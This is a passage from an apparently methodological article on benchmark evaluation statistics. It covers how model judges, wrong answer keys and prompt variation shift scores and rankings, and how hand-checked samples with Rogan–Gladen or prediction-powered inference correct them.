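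The earlier *UTBoost* (2025) also added tests and repaired the program that reads the test results. This changed 11 of 45 positions on SWE-bench Verified and 18 of 44 on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. When Yu and colleagues applied the UTBoost tests to their 30 agents, the top agent lost only one point and stayed first. A regrade may leave the leader in place because it was not strict enough.

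### When the order survives

Changing the grader can reverse the order of two methods only if it shifts their scores by amounts that differ by more than the gap between them. Berriche and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade nine models' answers to cybersecurity questions, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade the same answers. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of the verdicts, no model's score moved by more than 0.22 points, and the rankings were nearly identical.

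Larger changes in scores can also leave the ranking unchanged. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) tests translations of mathematics into formal code. Switching to a different judge raised every model's score on one measure by 3.5 to 9.2 points, but the ranking stayed the same. The comparison also checked whether one of the judges, gpt-oss-120b, had favoured its own answers when grading them. It apparently had not, because its score rose by 8.4 points under the independent judge. Three judges for *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025) gave scores that differed by about 3.4 to 9.3 points, depending on the model, but agreed on the order of the top models examined.

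On questions about images, the share of rejected answers that are acceptable varies widely between benchmarks. Ye and colleagues used a model judge to recheck more than 36,000 answers that official graders had marked wrong on six benchmarks. People reviewed 570 of these and agreed with 97.6% of the judge's acceptances. On ST-VQA, which asks about text in photographs, 28% to 48% of the answers marked wrong for each model were acceptable. On ChartQA-Machine, where most answers are numbers or similarly restricted, the share was at most 4%.

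Even so, the order of the four open-weight models changed on only two of the six benchmarks, TextVQA and DocVQA, and each time only one pair of neighbours swapped. Ye and colleagues warn that the average correction was larger than the smallest gap between neighbours, for example 9.2 points against 1.4 on ST-VQA. But corrections can change the ranking only if they differ between models. On ST-VQA they ranged from 7.5 to 10.8 points, a spread of 3.3 points that could have reversed the closest pair but didn't.

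*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated image generators with a model judge that checks whether pictures get facts right. When people corrected the judge's errors on 50 images from five generators, only second and third place swapped. With about ten images per generator, one correction can move a score by ten points, so this is weak evidence that the full ranking is stable.

A second test in *KnowVis* compared rankings of ten generators. Switching to either of two other judges changed the order of about four of the 45 pairs, and rerunning the original judge with the same settings also changed about four. A model judge has prediction noise of its own, so an evaluator who sees two methods swap places under a new judge should first rerun the old judge to check whether they swap then too.

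The quality of the judge probably matters too. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compared rankings from three judges. The rankings from Llama-4-Scout and DeepSeek-v3 were very similar, while those from the much smaller Qwen3-4B differed slightly more from DeepSeek-v3's. None of the changes in ranking were significant.

Checking the graders by hand need not take long. In the running example, A and B produced 400 answers. If two graders disagreed on 8% of these, as Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini did on GPT-5's answers, a person would have 32 to read, preferably without knowing which method wrote each one. Adding more model judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes. For the same reason, the person should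 also check some answers on which the graders agreed.

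## How common are wrong answer keys, and do corrections change the ranking?

Even a perfect grader gives wrong marks if the answer key is wrong, and repeating the run or changing the judge doesn't fix this. Recent audits found faults in a quarter to almost half of the questions on some leading benchmarks. Many of those faults are not wrong keys, and correcting the faults often doesn't change the ranking.

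### Wrong keys, ambiguous questions and unanswerable questions

A key is wrong if the question has a definite right answer and the key contains a different one. One question in Humanity's Last Exam was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The task was to give the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. According to the key, the rate was below 1 because of small numerical differences in the hardware. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed the answer to exactly 1, because in theory the model assigns the same probabilities in both roles.

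An ambiguous question has several defensible answers, but the key accepts only one. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) found medical questions that ask for the "second most common" of something when the ranking depends on the country or year.

An unanswerable question lacks necessary information or has no correct option. Some of the medical questions refer to a photograph that the benchmark doesn't include. In ThaiExam, a set of Thai exam questions, one item asks how many nouns a passage contains. The correct answer is seven, but a text-recognition program misread the Thai numeral for seven as a three, so none of the options was right.

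Wrong answer keys are the easiest errors to fix, because an evaluator can correct the key and rescore stored outputs. Fixing an ambiguous or unanswerable question usually means rewording it and rerunning every method on it.

### What the audits found

Early estimates of a benchmark's error rate can be far off, as they were for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) says the rate was estimated at 7% when the benchmark was released. By October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and used 10% as a cautious figure. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, for a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%). The share was similar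 in Tiers 1–3 (128 of 300) and Tier 4 (19 of 50). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical", which may be why the mathematicians who vetted the problems missed so many. The 42% includes faults of every kind, so the share of wrong answer keys is probably lower.

Estimates for Humanity's Last Exam also vary. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, estimated that 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were faulty, plus or minus 3.7 points. The benchmark's makers found 18% in their own check. Zhai and colleagues then reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, leading models attempted it eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decision. The team kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

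Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies the answer, which doesn't affect scores, so the count overstates the problem. The published results allow a better estimate. The revisions raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 7.8 points on all text-only questions and by 29.9 points on those with a revised question or answer. If its marks on the other questions stayed the same, the revised ones made up 7.8/29.9, or 26%, of the text-only questions. The figures for four of the other six models give the same share.

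The type of fault depended on the subject. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check, more than 92% had a valid problem statement but 37% had a wrong answer. Biology and medicine showed a similar pattern. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the reviewers often couldn't decide whether the answer was right.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) covered many more benchmarks in less depth. Its system, Auto Benchmark Audit, used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect the instructions, tests and reference answers of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major problems in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. Wrong keys account for only some of these problems. In mathematics, 65% of the major problems were unclear or incomplete instructions, so at most about 6% of the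 tasks had a wrong key or some other fault in the evaluation.

When people checked 56 of the major findings, they confirmed 73% fully and 91% at least in part. If the 73% rate held for all the major findings, the share of tasks with a major problem would fall from 26% to roughly 19%. But the audit also misses problems. Of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently fixed, a version of the audit that also read the agents' logs found 14.

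### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong keys

Benchmark builders often keep only the questions that current models fail, as Humanity's Last Exam did. This also selects for questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examined 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard test for image classifiers, whose labels two teams had rechecked. About 11% of the original labels were wrong, but the share was 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. These figures imply that about one in five of the wrongly labelled images were among the 1,892, compared with one in sixty of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the 1,892 were correctly labelled images of a single object that no classifier recognised, the kind of image that selecting for universal failure is meant to find.

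Careful selection afterwards can prevent this. ImageNet-A also began with images that a classifier got wrong, but people then picked out clear pictures of single objects. Guo's audit found that about 10% of ImageNet-A's labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

Removing easy questions also raises the share of wrong keys. CritPt v2's hard subset leaves out 30 of the 70 problems because models always solved them. A problem with a wrong key would almost never be among those 30, so if 5% of all 70 keys were wrong, almost 9% of the remaining 40 would be wrong.

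The corrected scores on Humanity's Last Exam fit this explanation. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the revised questions and, by the 26% estimate, about 24% on the rest. Many of the revised questions may have passed the original screen only because their keys were wrong. But the reviewers had seen models' answers, and may have favoured those answers when they chose the new keys.

### What a wrong key does to a score

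Suppose a share $e$ of the questions has a wrong key, and a method answers a share $p$ of all questions correctly, whatever the key says. On questions with a sound key it scores $p$. On the others, its correct answers count as wrong. A wrong answer counts as right only if it matches the wrong key, which happens with probability $q$. The method's observed accuracy is therefore

$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)\,q$$

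The value of $q$ depends on the answer format. It is close to zero on FrontierMath, where most answers are large integers or complicated expressions. It is 1/3 for a method that picks at random among the incorrect options of a four-option question, and 1 on a yes/no question, which has only one wrong answer.

If methods A and B have the same $q$, their observed gap is

$$[1-e(1+q)]\,(p_A-p_B)$$

With 5% wrong keys and $q=0.1$, a ten-point gap shrinks to 9.5 points and the order stays the same. If $q$ differs between methods, the method that matches more wrong keys gains an advantage. For example, if two methods both have a true accuracy of 60% and 10% of the keys are wrong, a method with $q=0.3$ will score 1.2 points higher than one with $q=0$.

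A perfect method scores $1-e$, so wrong keys also put a ceiling on the benchmark. Near that ceiling, most of the remaining failures come from the key. The table assumes 5% wrong keys and $q=0.1$:

| True accuracy | Observed accuracy | Share of marked failures on questions with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.9% | 7% |
| 60% | 57.2% | 11% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 34% |
| 97% | 92.2% | 64% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

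Faulty answer keys may have limited the highest possible score on FrontierMath. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that models had solved 165 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 (57%) at least once across 127 recorded runs. It allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and concluded that another 20% were probably too hard for current models. The later audit found faults in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3. If every fault had made the answer key wrong, the highest possible score would have been 57%. The exact match must be partly a coincidence, because some faulty problems probably had usable keys and some sound ones were probably too hard. Even so, many of the problems that seemed too hard in 2025 were probably faulty.

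The formula assumes that a method is equally accurate on questions with sound and with wrong keys. A more general version avoids this assumption. If $p_s$ is the method's accuracy on the sound questions and $m$ is the share of wrong keys that it matches, its observed accuracy is

$$(1-e)\,p_s + e\,m$$

A perfect method matches none of the wrong keys ($m=0$). A method that has memorised the key from its training data could match nearly all of them ($m$ close to 1). When 5% of the keys are wrong, a method that gets 97% of the other questions right will outscore a perfect one if it matches more than 57% of the wrong keys.

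Some models may match wrong reference answers more often than others do. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) examined reward models, which developers use to score other models' answers during training. On preference questions whose reference answers were probably wrong, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the reference 78% of the time, while similar models agreed 38% of the time. Land and Bikel suspect contamination or tuning towards the benchmark, but they could not inspect the training data, and the model's errors may simply resemble those in the benchmark's labels.

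### When corrections changed the order

Corrections to five benchmarks had very different effects on the rankings, and the ranking on the benchmark with the most errors was among the most stable. One of the five, POPE, tests whether models can tell if a named object appears in a photograph. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel its 500 images and compared 17 models on the old and new labels.

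| Benchmark | Faulty questions | Change in the order |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88 of 997 | DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second |
| POPE | 9.3% of "yes" keys and 1.7% of "no" keys wrong, others ambiguous | InternVL2.5-26B fell from 1st to 10th, and InternVL2.5-78B rose from 12th to 2nd |
| ImageNet-Hard, images from ImageNet | 32% | Top-ten models moved by up to two places |
| Humanity's Last Exam | About 26% of text-only questions | One tie broken among seven models |
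| FrontierMath | 42% | Similar order |

Epoch AI reports that scores on the corrected FrontierMath are higher "across the board", as the formula predicts if hardly any method matches a wrong key. In that case, every method loses the same share of its correct answers to wrong keys, so all scores shrink by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. The benchmark still becomes less informative, because a question that every method fails can't distinguish between methods.

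On Humanity's Last Exam, corrections did not change the ranking, mainly because most of the gaps between models were large. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 7.1 points before the corrections and by 4.9 after them. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first, but these were only about a quarter of the text-only questions, too few to reverse a seven-point lead.

The leading models on POPE were much closer together, with the top 12 within 1.4 points of each other on F1, the main score. F1 combines the share of present objects that a model reports with the share of its reports that are correct. The models also differed in how often they said yes, with InternVL2.5-26B doing so on 54% of the questions and InternVL2.5-78B on 44%. Most of the wrong keys were "yes" keys for objects that weren't there, so the model that said yes more often gained from them. The published counts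 imply that the 26B model matched roughly 73% of the wrong or ambiguous "yes" keys and the 78B model roughly 45%.

The 26B model also fell by plain accuracy, from third place to joint 13th, so the choice of F1 doesn't explain the reversal. However, the rankings by precision and by recall, which F1 combines, stayed roughly the same. The corrections changed the balance between the models' precision and recall, and the scores were close enough for this to reorder the table.

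GSM8K's school mathematics problems are easy for current models, so their scores are all near 100%. If the best methods get 97% to 99% of the questions with clear, correct keys right, their scores on those questions differ by at most two points. If 5% of all the questions have wrong or ambiguous keys, differences on that 5% can easily outweigh the two-point gap.

Some of DeepSeek-R1's jump may have come from better grading, so it is weaker evidence about wrong keys than it looks. Truong and colleagues took their data from HELM, a public leaderboard whose grader rejected "$7.00" when the key was 7. They looked more closely at the first 100 questions and judged about 30 invalid. About 28 of these had grading faults, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong key.

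### How reviewers find faulty questions

Experts can't recheck thousands of difficult questions every year, so most audits first narrow the list. One way is to look for questions that strong methods fail and weak methods pass. In AIR-Bench, a safety test, one prompt used "bird" as slang for a woman and asked for a character based on a stereotype. Models that wrote about an actual bird scored higher than those that understood the slang.

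Truong and colleagues made this idea precise with the *Rasch model*, in which a method with ability $\theta$ solves a question of difficulty $z$ with probability

$$\sigma(\theta-z), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-x)}$$

Under this model, better methods are more likely to solve each question. Across methods, the marks on any question should therefore have a correlation of zero or more with the marks on any other question and with the total scores. A question with negative correlations needs checking.

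The team ranked the questions in each of nine benchmarks by their correlations with the other questions and gave experts the 50 most suspicious from each. On the benchmark where this worked best, the experts confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 (84%). The faults included grading errors and ambiguous wording as well as wrong answer keys. A sound question that requires an unusual skill can also correlate negatively with the others, so experts still need to check the flagged questions.

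This technique needs many methods. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Suppose a sound question's marks have a true correlation of 0.3 with the total scores. With six methods, as in the running example, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.4, so almost a quarter of such questions would show a negative correlation by chance. With 80 methods, the standard error is about 0.1, and this would almost never happen.

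Land and Bikel used *item response theory*, the family of models to which the Rasch model belongs. In their version, the probability that a model matches the key is

$$c+(d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is again the model's ability and $b$ the question's difficulty, while $a$ controls how steeply the probability changes with ability. The floor $c$ is the probability for a very weak model, and the ceiling $d$ is the probability for a very strong one. If the answer key is correct, $d$ should be close to 1. Stronger models match a wrong key less often, so a curve that falls towards 0 fits better. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, with $d=1$ and with $d=0$, and flagged the question if the falling curve fitted the marks better.

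Applied to 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks, the technique flagged 874 questions. Of these, 81% had a wrong or subjective key, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. Because there were about 18,000 unflagged questions, that 3% amounts to roughly 550 faulty questions. The technique caught about 710, a little over half of all the faulty questions.

These rates depend on the judgment of GPT-5.4, the language model that decided which keys were wrong. Precision also falls when fewer models are used. Among the 100 most suspicious questions, the share with a wrong key was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

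Language models can also review the questions. For GSM8K, Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 each question with its key and several models' responses, and people confirmed 98% of the faults it reported. This works well on easy questions, which the reviewing model can nearly always answer correctly. It may not be able to answer FrontierMath questions, so human review matters more there. More FrontierMath questions also turned out to be faulty than the AI-assisted review had first flagged.

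### Corrections that favour one method

Developers naturally examine the questions their own method failed. If they correct only the wrong keys they find this way, they bias the comparison, even if every correction is right.

Suppose methods A and B each answer 60% of 200 questions correctly, and 20 of the answer keys are wrong. On those 20 questions, each method gives 12 correct answers that are marked wrong and two wrong answers that are marked correct. A's developers check the 18 questions on which A was marked wrong and correct those keys. A now scores 14 on the 20 questions, including the two wrong answers still marked correct. If the two methods' answers are independent, B averages only 11 after rescoring. A therefore leads by three questions, or 1.5 percentage points, although the methods are equally good. If the developers don't rescore B, A leads by 12 questions, or six percentage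 points.

A fair correction to the answer key doesn't depend on which method failed. If reviewers can't check every question, they can check all those on which any method disagreed with the key, without knowing which method gave which answer. They can then rescore every method. They should also check a random sample of the remaining questions, because all the methods can give the same wrong answer as the key.

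A random sample of all questions also gives a rough estimate of $e$. If reviewers find three wrong keys among 50 questions, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 2% to 16%. The estimate is too low if reviewers miss subtle errors.

Dropping flagged questions can be selective too. Removing the tasks flagged by Auto Benchmark Audit raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Part of this rise would occur even if the flags were wrong, as long as they fell mostly on tasks that the agents had failed. For example, a method that solves 60 of 100 tasks rises to 67% when ten of its failures are removed. A test by Wang and colleagues suggests that the agents' failures did not lead the audit to flag additional tasks, but the higher scores alone don't show that the remaining tasks are sound.

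### When the tested models help to write the key

Strong models sometimes agree on the same wrong answer, for instance when a question contains a trap. Weak models guess and are sometimes right, while strong ones consistently miss the question, so the responses look just like those to a question with a wrong key. Another strong model reviewing the question may make the same mistake and recommend replacing a correct key. The "corrected" benchmark would then reward that mistake. Land and Bikel describe this danger and treat the questions they flag only as candidates for review. Removing GPT-5.4, which had judged the keys, from the 114 models barely changed the set of flagged questions, but this can't rule out errors that all the models share.

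HLE-Verified carries a similar risk. Its reviewers saw answers from leading models, and the Alibaba team that made it includes developers of Qwen, one of the models the team then tested. The results show no obvious favouritism towards Qwen. Qwen3-Max gained 34 points on the revised questions, and gains across the tested models ranged from 30 to 40. This comparison would not reveal a bias towards all leading models, because that would raise every score.

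### How many failures cast doubt on a key?

One failure is weak evidence against a key unless the method is nearly perfect. The table assumes that 5% of the keys are wrong, that the method never matches a wrong key, and that its solve rates on sound questions follow the Beta model from the second section:

| Accuracy on sound questions | Probability that the key is wrong after one failure | After five failures in five runs |
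|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 18% |
| 90% | 34% | 68% |
| 97% | 64% | 89% |

On a hard benchmark, a question that a method fails five times is still much more likely to be difficult than to have a wrong key. Strong agents are also more consistent than the Beta model predicts (see the second section), so more of their failures on questions with correct keys will repeat. This makes the last column too high for them.

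The methods' answers are more informative than the number of failures. If five runs give five different integers, the method probably can't solve the problem. If several unrelated methods give the same twelve-digit integer and the key lists a different one, a reviewer should check the key first.

### Scores from different versions

A corrected benchmark is in effect a new test. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 of the corrected FrontierMath, but some of the difference between that score and older ones comes from the repaired problems rather than from progress.

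Mixing scores from two versions of a benchmark in one table can reverse a ranking that holds on both. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 24.9% on the original Humanity's Last Exam and 36.4% on HLE-Verified. GPT-5.2 was clearly ahead on both, with 33.4% and 43.3%. A table with DeepSeek's score from HLE-Verified and GPT-5.2's from the original would put DeepSeek three points ahead. The makers' own HLE-Diamond adds another set of scores that readers could confuse with these.

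Land and Bikel found that later benchmarks had copied questions from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro along with their mistakes, sometimes into many generated variants. Correcting the original doesn't correct the copies, so two benchmarks may give the same ranking partly because they share wrong answer keys.

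## How do random noise and grading errors combine?

Method A's five-point lead over method B has a standard error of about three points from random noise alone. A grader or an answer key that favours A adds a second error, which the usual remedies for random noise do not reduce.

### Variance and bias

Let $\delta$ be the true gap and $d$ the measured one. If evaluators repeated the whole test with new questions and new runs, $d$ would scatter around an average, $E[d]$. The error of a single test therefore has two parts:

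$$d-\delta = (d-E[d]) + (E[d]-\delta)$$

The first part is chance and averages out to zero. The second part is the *bias*, which is the same in every repetition. When we square the error and average it, the cross term vanishes:

$$E[(d-\delta)^2] = \underbrace{\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B}{n}}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{(E[d]-\delta)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}$$

The variance is the one from the sample-size formula, so more runs ($K$) shrink part of it and more questions ($n$) shrink all of it. Neither appears in the bias, which comes from an extraction program, a grader or a key that treats the methods differently. (Errors that affect both methods equally usually just pull the gap towards zero.)

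In the earlier example of two equally good methods, uneven grading created a false gap of 4.8 points. The table shows what happens to that gap in larger tests, assuming a paired variance of 0.25, a fifth of it data noise:

| Questions | Runs of each method | Standard error, in points | Typical total error, in points | Chance that the false lead is significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 27% |
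| 200 | 5 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 62% |
| 200 | 20 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.8 | 4.9 | over 99% |

Running the 200 questions 20 times instead of once halves the standard error but reduces the total error by only a seventh. It also almost triples the chance of declaring the wrong winner.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* shows the same effect in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. Model judges scored the responses, and the target was the average over three judges and five prompt wordings. Ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one wording covered the target reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the intervals had narrowed around the result for that judge and wording.

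### How much comes from questions, prompts and judges?

The same study split the variance of average scores among its sources. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the choice among three model judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular items, and 12.4% from judges reacting differently to the prompt wordings. Repeated runs contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost.

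These shares describe the error in a method's score. The error in the gap between two methods' scores can be much smaller, because a judge's strictness mostly cancels out when it affects every method equally. The study acknowledges that its breakdown doesn't account for judges that are stricter with one method than with another.

On MMLU, which is graded with an answer key instead of a judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for only 2.7%. The 2.7% figure excludes a fifth wording, which didn't tell models to answer with a letter and so produced many cut-off responses. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share due to prompts to 70%, but most of that share would have come from the rule for scoring missing answers.

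Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found that the prompt had a much larger effect. They added typos, spaces or quotation marks to prompts, or paraphrased them, without changing the right answer. These changes accounted for about half of the variance in most open-weight models' marks, and for over a quarter in GPT-5's and Claude Opus 4.5's. A single type of change altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. They ran each version only once, so the prompt's share also includes random variation between runs, and they treat it as an upper bound.

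The two results are compatible, partly because quotation marks and typos are harsher changes than four sensible instructions, and partly because the studies break down variation in different quantities. Romanou and colleagues analysed marks on individual questions. If a typo flips some questions from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, the flips largely cancel in the average. But if a wording lowers the solve rate on every question, averaging over more questions doesn't remove the effect.

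Wang counts prompt format and answer extraction among the possible sources of prediction noise. This applies when they vary from run to run. If every run uses the same prompt and extraction program, their effect is part of the bias.

### Correcting the scores from a hand-checked sample

An evaluator who can't replace a faulty grader can measure its errors and subtract them. Someone marks a random sample of each method's answers by hand, which gives estimates of $s$ and $f$, the shares of right and wrong answers that the grader accepts. Solving the earlier formula for observed accuracy, $a = sp+f(1-p)$, for the true accuracy gives

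$$\hat p = \frac{a-\hat f}{\hat s-\hat f}$$

This is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. If the sample contains $m_1$ right and $m_0$ wrong answers, the variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{\dfrac{a(1-a)}{n}+\hat p^2\,\dfrac{\hat s(1-\hat s)}{m_1}+(1-\hat p)^2\,\dfrac{\hat f(1-\hat f)}{m_0}}{(\hat s-\hat f)^2}$$

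The last two terms in the numerator account for the uncertainty in $\hat s$ and $\hat f$. When the grader barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, the denominator is small, which magnifies every term in the numerator.

Suppose a model judge produced the marks in the running example, and a person now checks both methods' answers to the same 50 questions:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
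| Right answers in the sample, and how many the judge accepted | 30, of which 28 | 32, of which 27 |
| Wrong answers in the sample, and how many the judge accepted | 20, of which 3 | 18, of which 1 |
| $\hat s$ and $\hat f$ | 93.3% and 15.0% | 84.4% and 5.6% |
| Judge's score on all 200 questions | 62% | 57% |
| Corrected accuracy | 60.0% | 65.3% |
| Standard error, in points | 6.9 | 7.3 |

After the correction, B leads by 5.3 points. If we treat the two corrected scores as independent, the 95% interval for A's lead runs from −25 to 14 points. Treating $\hat s$ and $\hat f$ as exact would give a misleadingly narrow interval, from −17 to 7. The first interval is somewhat too wide because it ignores pairing and treats the checked answers as separate from the 200. Even so, 50 checked answers per method are enough to cast doubt on A's lead but far too few to establish that B leads.

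Pooling the checks and using the same $s$ and $f$ for both methods saves labour, but it assumes that the judge treats the methods alike, which the checks were meant to test. In this example, the pooled rates are $s$ = 88.7% and $f$ = 10.5%, and the "corrected" gap is 5/0.782, or 6.4 points in A's favour.

When a sample contains no grading errors, the formula treats the judge as perfect, even though 50 agreements out of 50 are compatible with an error rate of 7%. Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure when estimating each rate, which keeps the interval from becoming too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used resampling instead. It estimated the classifier's error rates from 164 hand-labelled pairs of review comments, then drew new values of those rates and a new set of papers in each of 10,000 resamples.

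### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) skips $s$ and $f$ and directly estimates how far the judge is off on average. Its simplest form adds the average difference between the human and judge marks in the sample to the judge's score:

$$\hat p_{\text{PPI}} = a + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\text{human mark}_j-\text{judge mark}_j)$$

For A this gives 62 − 2 = 60%, and for B 57 + 8 = 65%. Because the person checked the same questions for both methods, the correction can also be applied directly to the gap. On those 50 questions, A was ahead by three according to the judge's grades, but B was ahead by two according to the person's. The judge overstated A's lead by five questions out of 50, or ten points, so the correction turns A's five-point lead into a five-point deficit. If the judge's 11 mistakes fell on different questions, the corrected gap has a standard error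 of 7.2 points and an interval from −19 to 9.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human marks and gives the judge a weight $\lambda$, chosen to minimise the variance:

$$\text{gap} = \text{human gap}+\lambda\,(\text{judge's gap on all questions}-\text{judge's gap in the sample})$$

Here the result is −4 + λ(5 − 6), which lies between −4 and −5 points for weights λ between 0 and 1. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, so the result depends almost entirely on the human marks.

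Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human marks the combination is worth:

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1-\rho^2\,(1-m/n)}$$

$\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones. For method A, $\rho^2$ is 0.62, so 50 checked answers count as about 94. Even a perfect judge can't raise this above $n$, which is only 200 here, so on a small benchmark it may be simpler to check every answer by hand. Arawjo recommends at least 30 randomly drawn human labels per method and considers a judge with $\rho^2$ below 0.2 not worth using. Adjusting the judge's prompt on the checked answers would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

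### How well the corrections work with model judges

PPI gives narrower intervals than Rogan–Gladen, both in theory and in practice. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that PPI has lower variance for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. They also estimated how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred one model to another, using human votes on a tenth of the data (41 to 49 comparisons). The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. In some of the tests, intervals from the judge's raw verdicts never contained the true value.

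Lee and colleagues found that their Rogan–Gladen intervals covered the true win rates of six Arena models 95% to 99% of the time. However, none of their seven judges gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone would have given. By their formula, a judge that is equally reliable on right and wrong answers has to be correct about 85% of the time to beat human labels, even with unlimited judge-marked data. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also found that having to estimate the error rates weakened tests substantially. With 100 human labels and 10,000 judge marks, every practical test was weaker than an ideal test that used the true values of $s$ and $f$.

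Rogan–Gladen has one advantage over PPI. If reviewers deliberately check more wrong answers than a random sample would contain, PPI becomes biased, but $s$ and $f$ stay the same as long as the judge errs at the same rates on checked and unchecked answers.

Comparing two methods is harder than scoring one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large as the judge:

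| Estimate | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 4.8 | – |
| Judge's raw marks | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The judge's $s-f$ was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies errors elevenfold. PPI++ was the only method that ranked the better model first, but it overestimated the lead and its interval excluded the true value. On mathematics questions, where the models were almost tied, the raw marks and the shared correction both gave Qwen a significant lead, while the PPI++ interval included the true gap. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting $s-f$ for each model and making a weaker claim when it is low.

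The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on raw judge marks gave false alarms about 37% of the time even when Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81. In a constructed example, a judge agreed closely with a person but also rewarded length. Its marks showed no difference between two versions of a writing tool, one of which wrote more briefly. Fifteen checked items per version were enough to show that the briefer version was better by 1.4 points on a 25-point scale.

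### Counting the disputed marks

A simpler check needs no estimate of $s$ or $f$. A leads B by 25 discordant questions to 15. The lead is safe from grading errors if the disputed marks could not close it even if every one went against A. Different regradings move the lead by different amounts:

| Marks before | Marks after | Change in A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Only A right | Both right, or both wrong | −1 |
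| Both right, or both wrong | Only B right | −1 |
| Only A right | Only B right | −2 |
| Both right | Both wrong (or the reverse) | 0 |

Regrading one answer changes A's ten-question lead over B by one, so ten regradings in B's favor would produce a tie. Correcting the answer key changes the lead by two when A's answer becomes wrong and B's becomes right, so five such corrections would be enough. Changes in A's favor would widen the lead by the same amounts.

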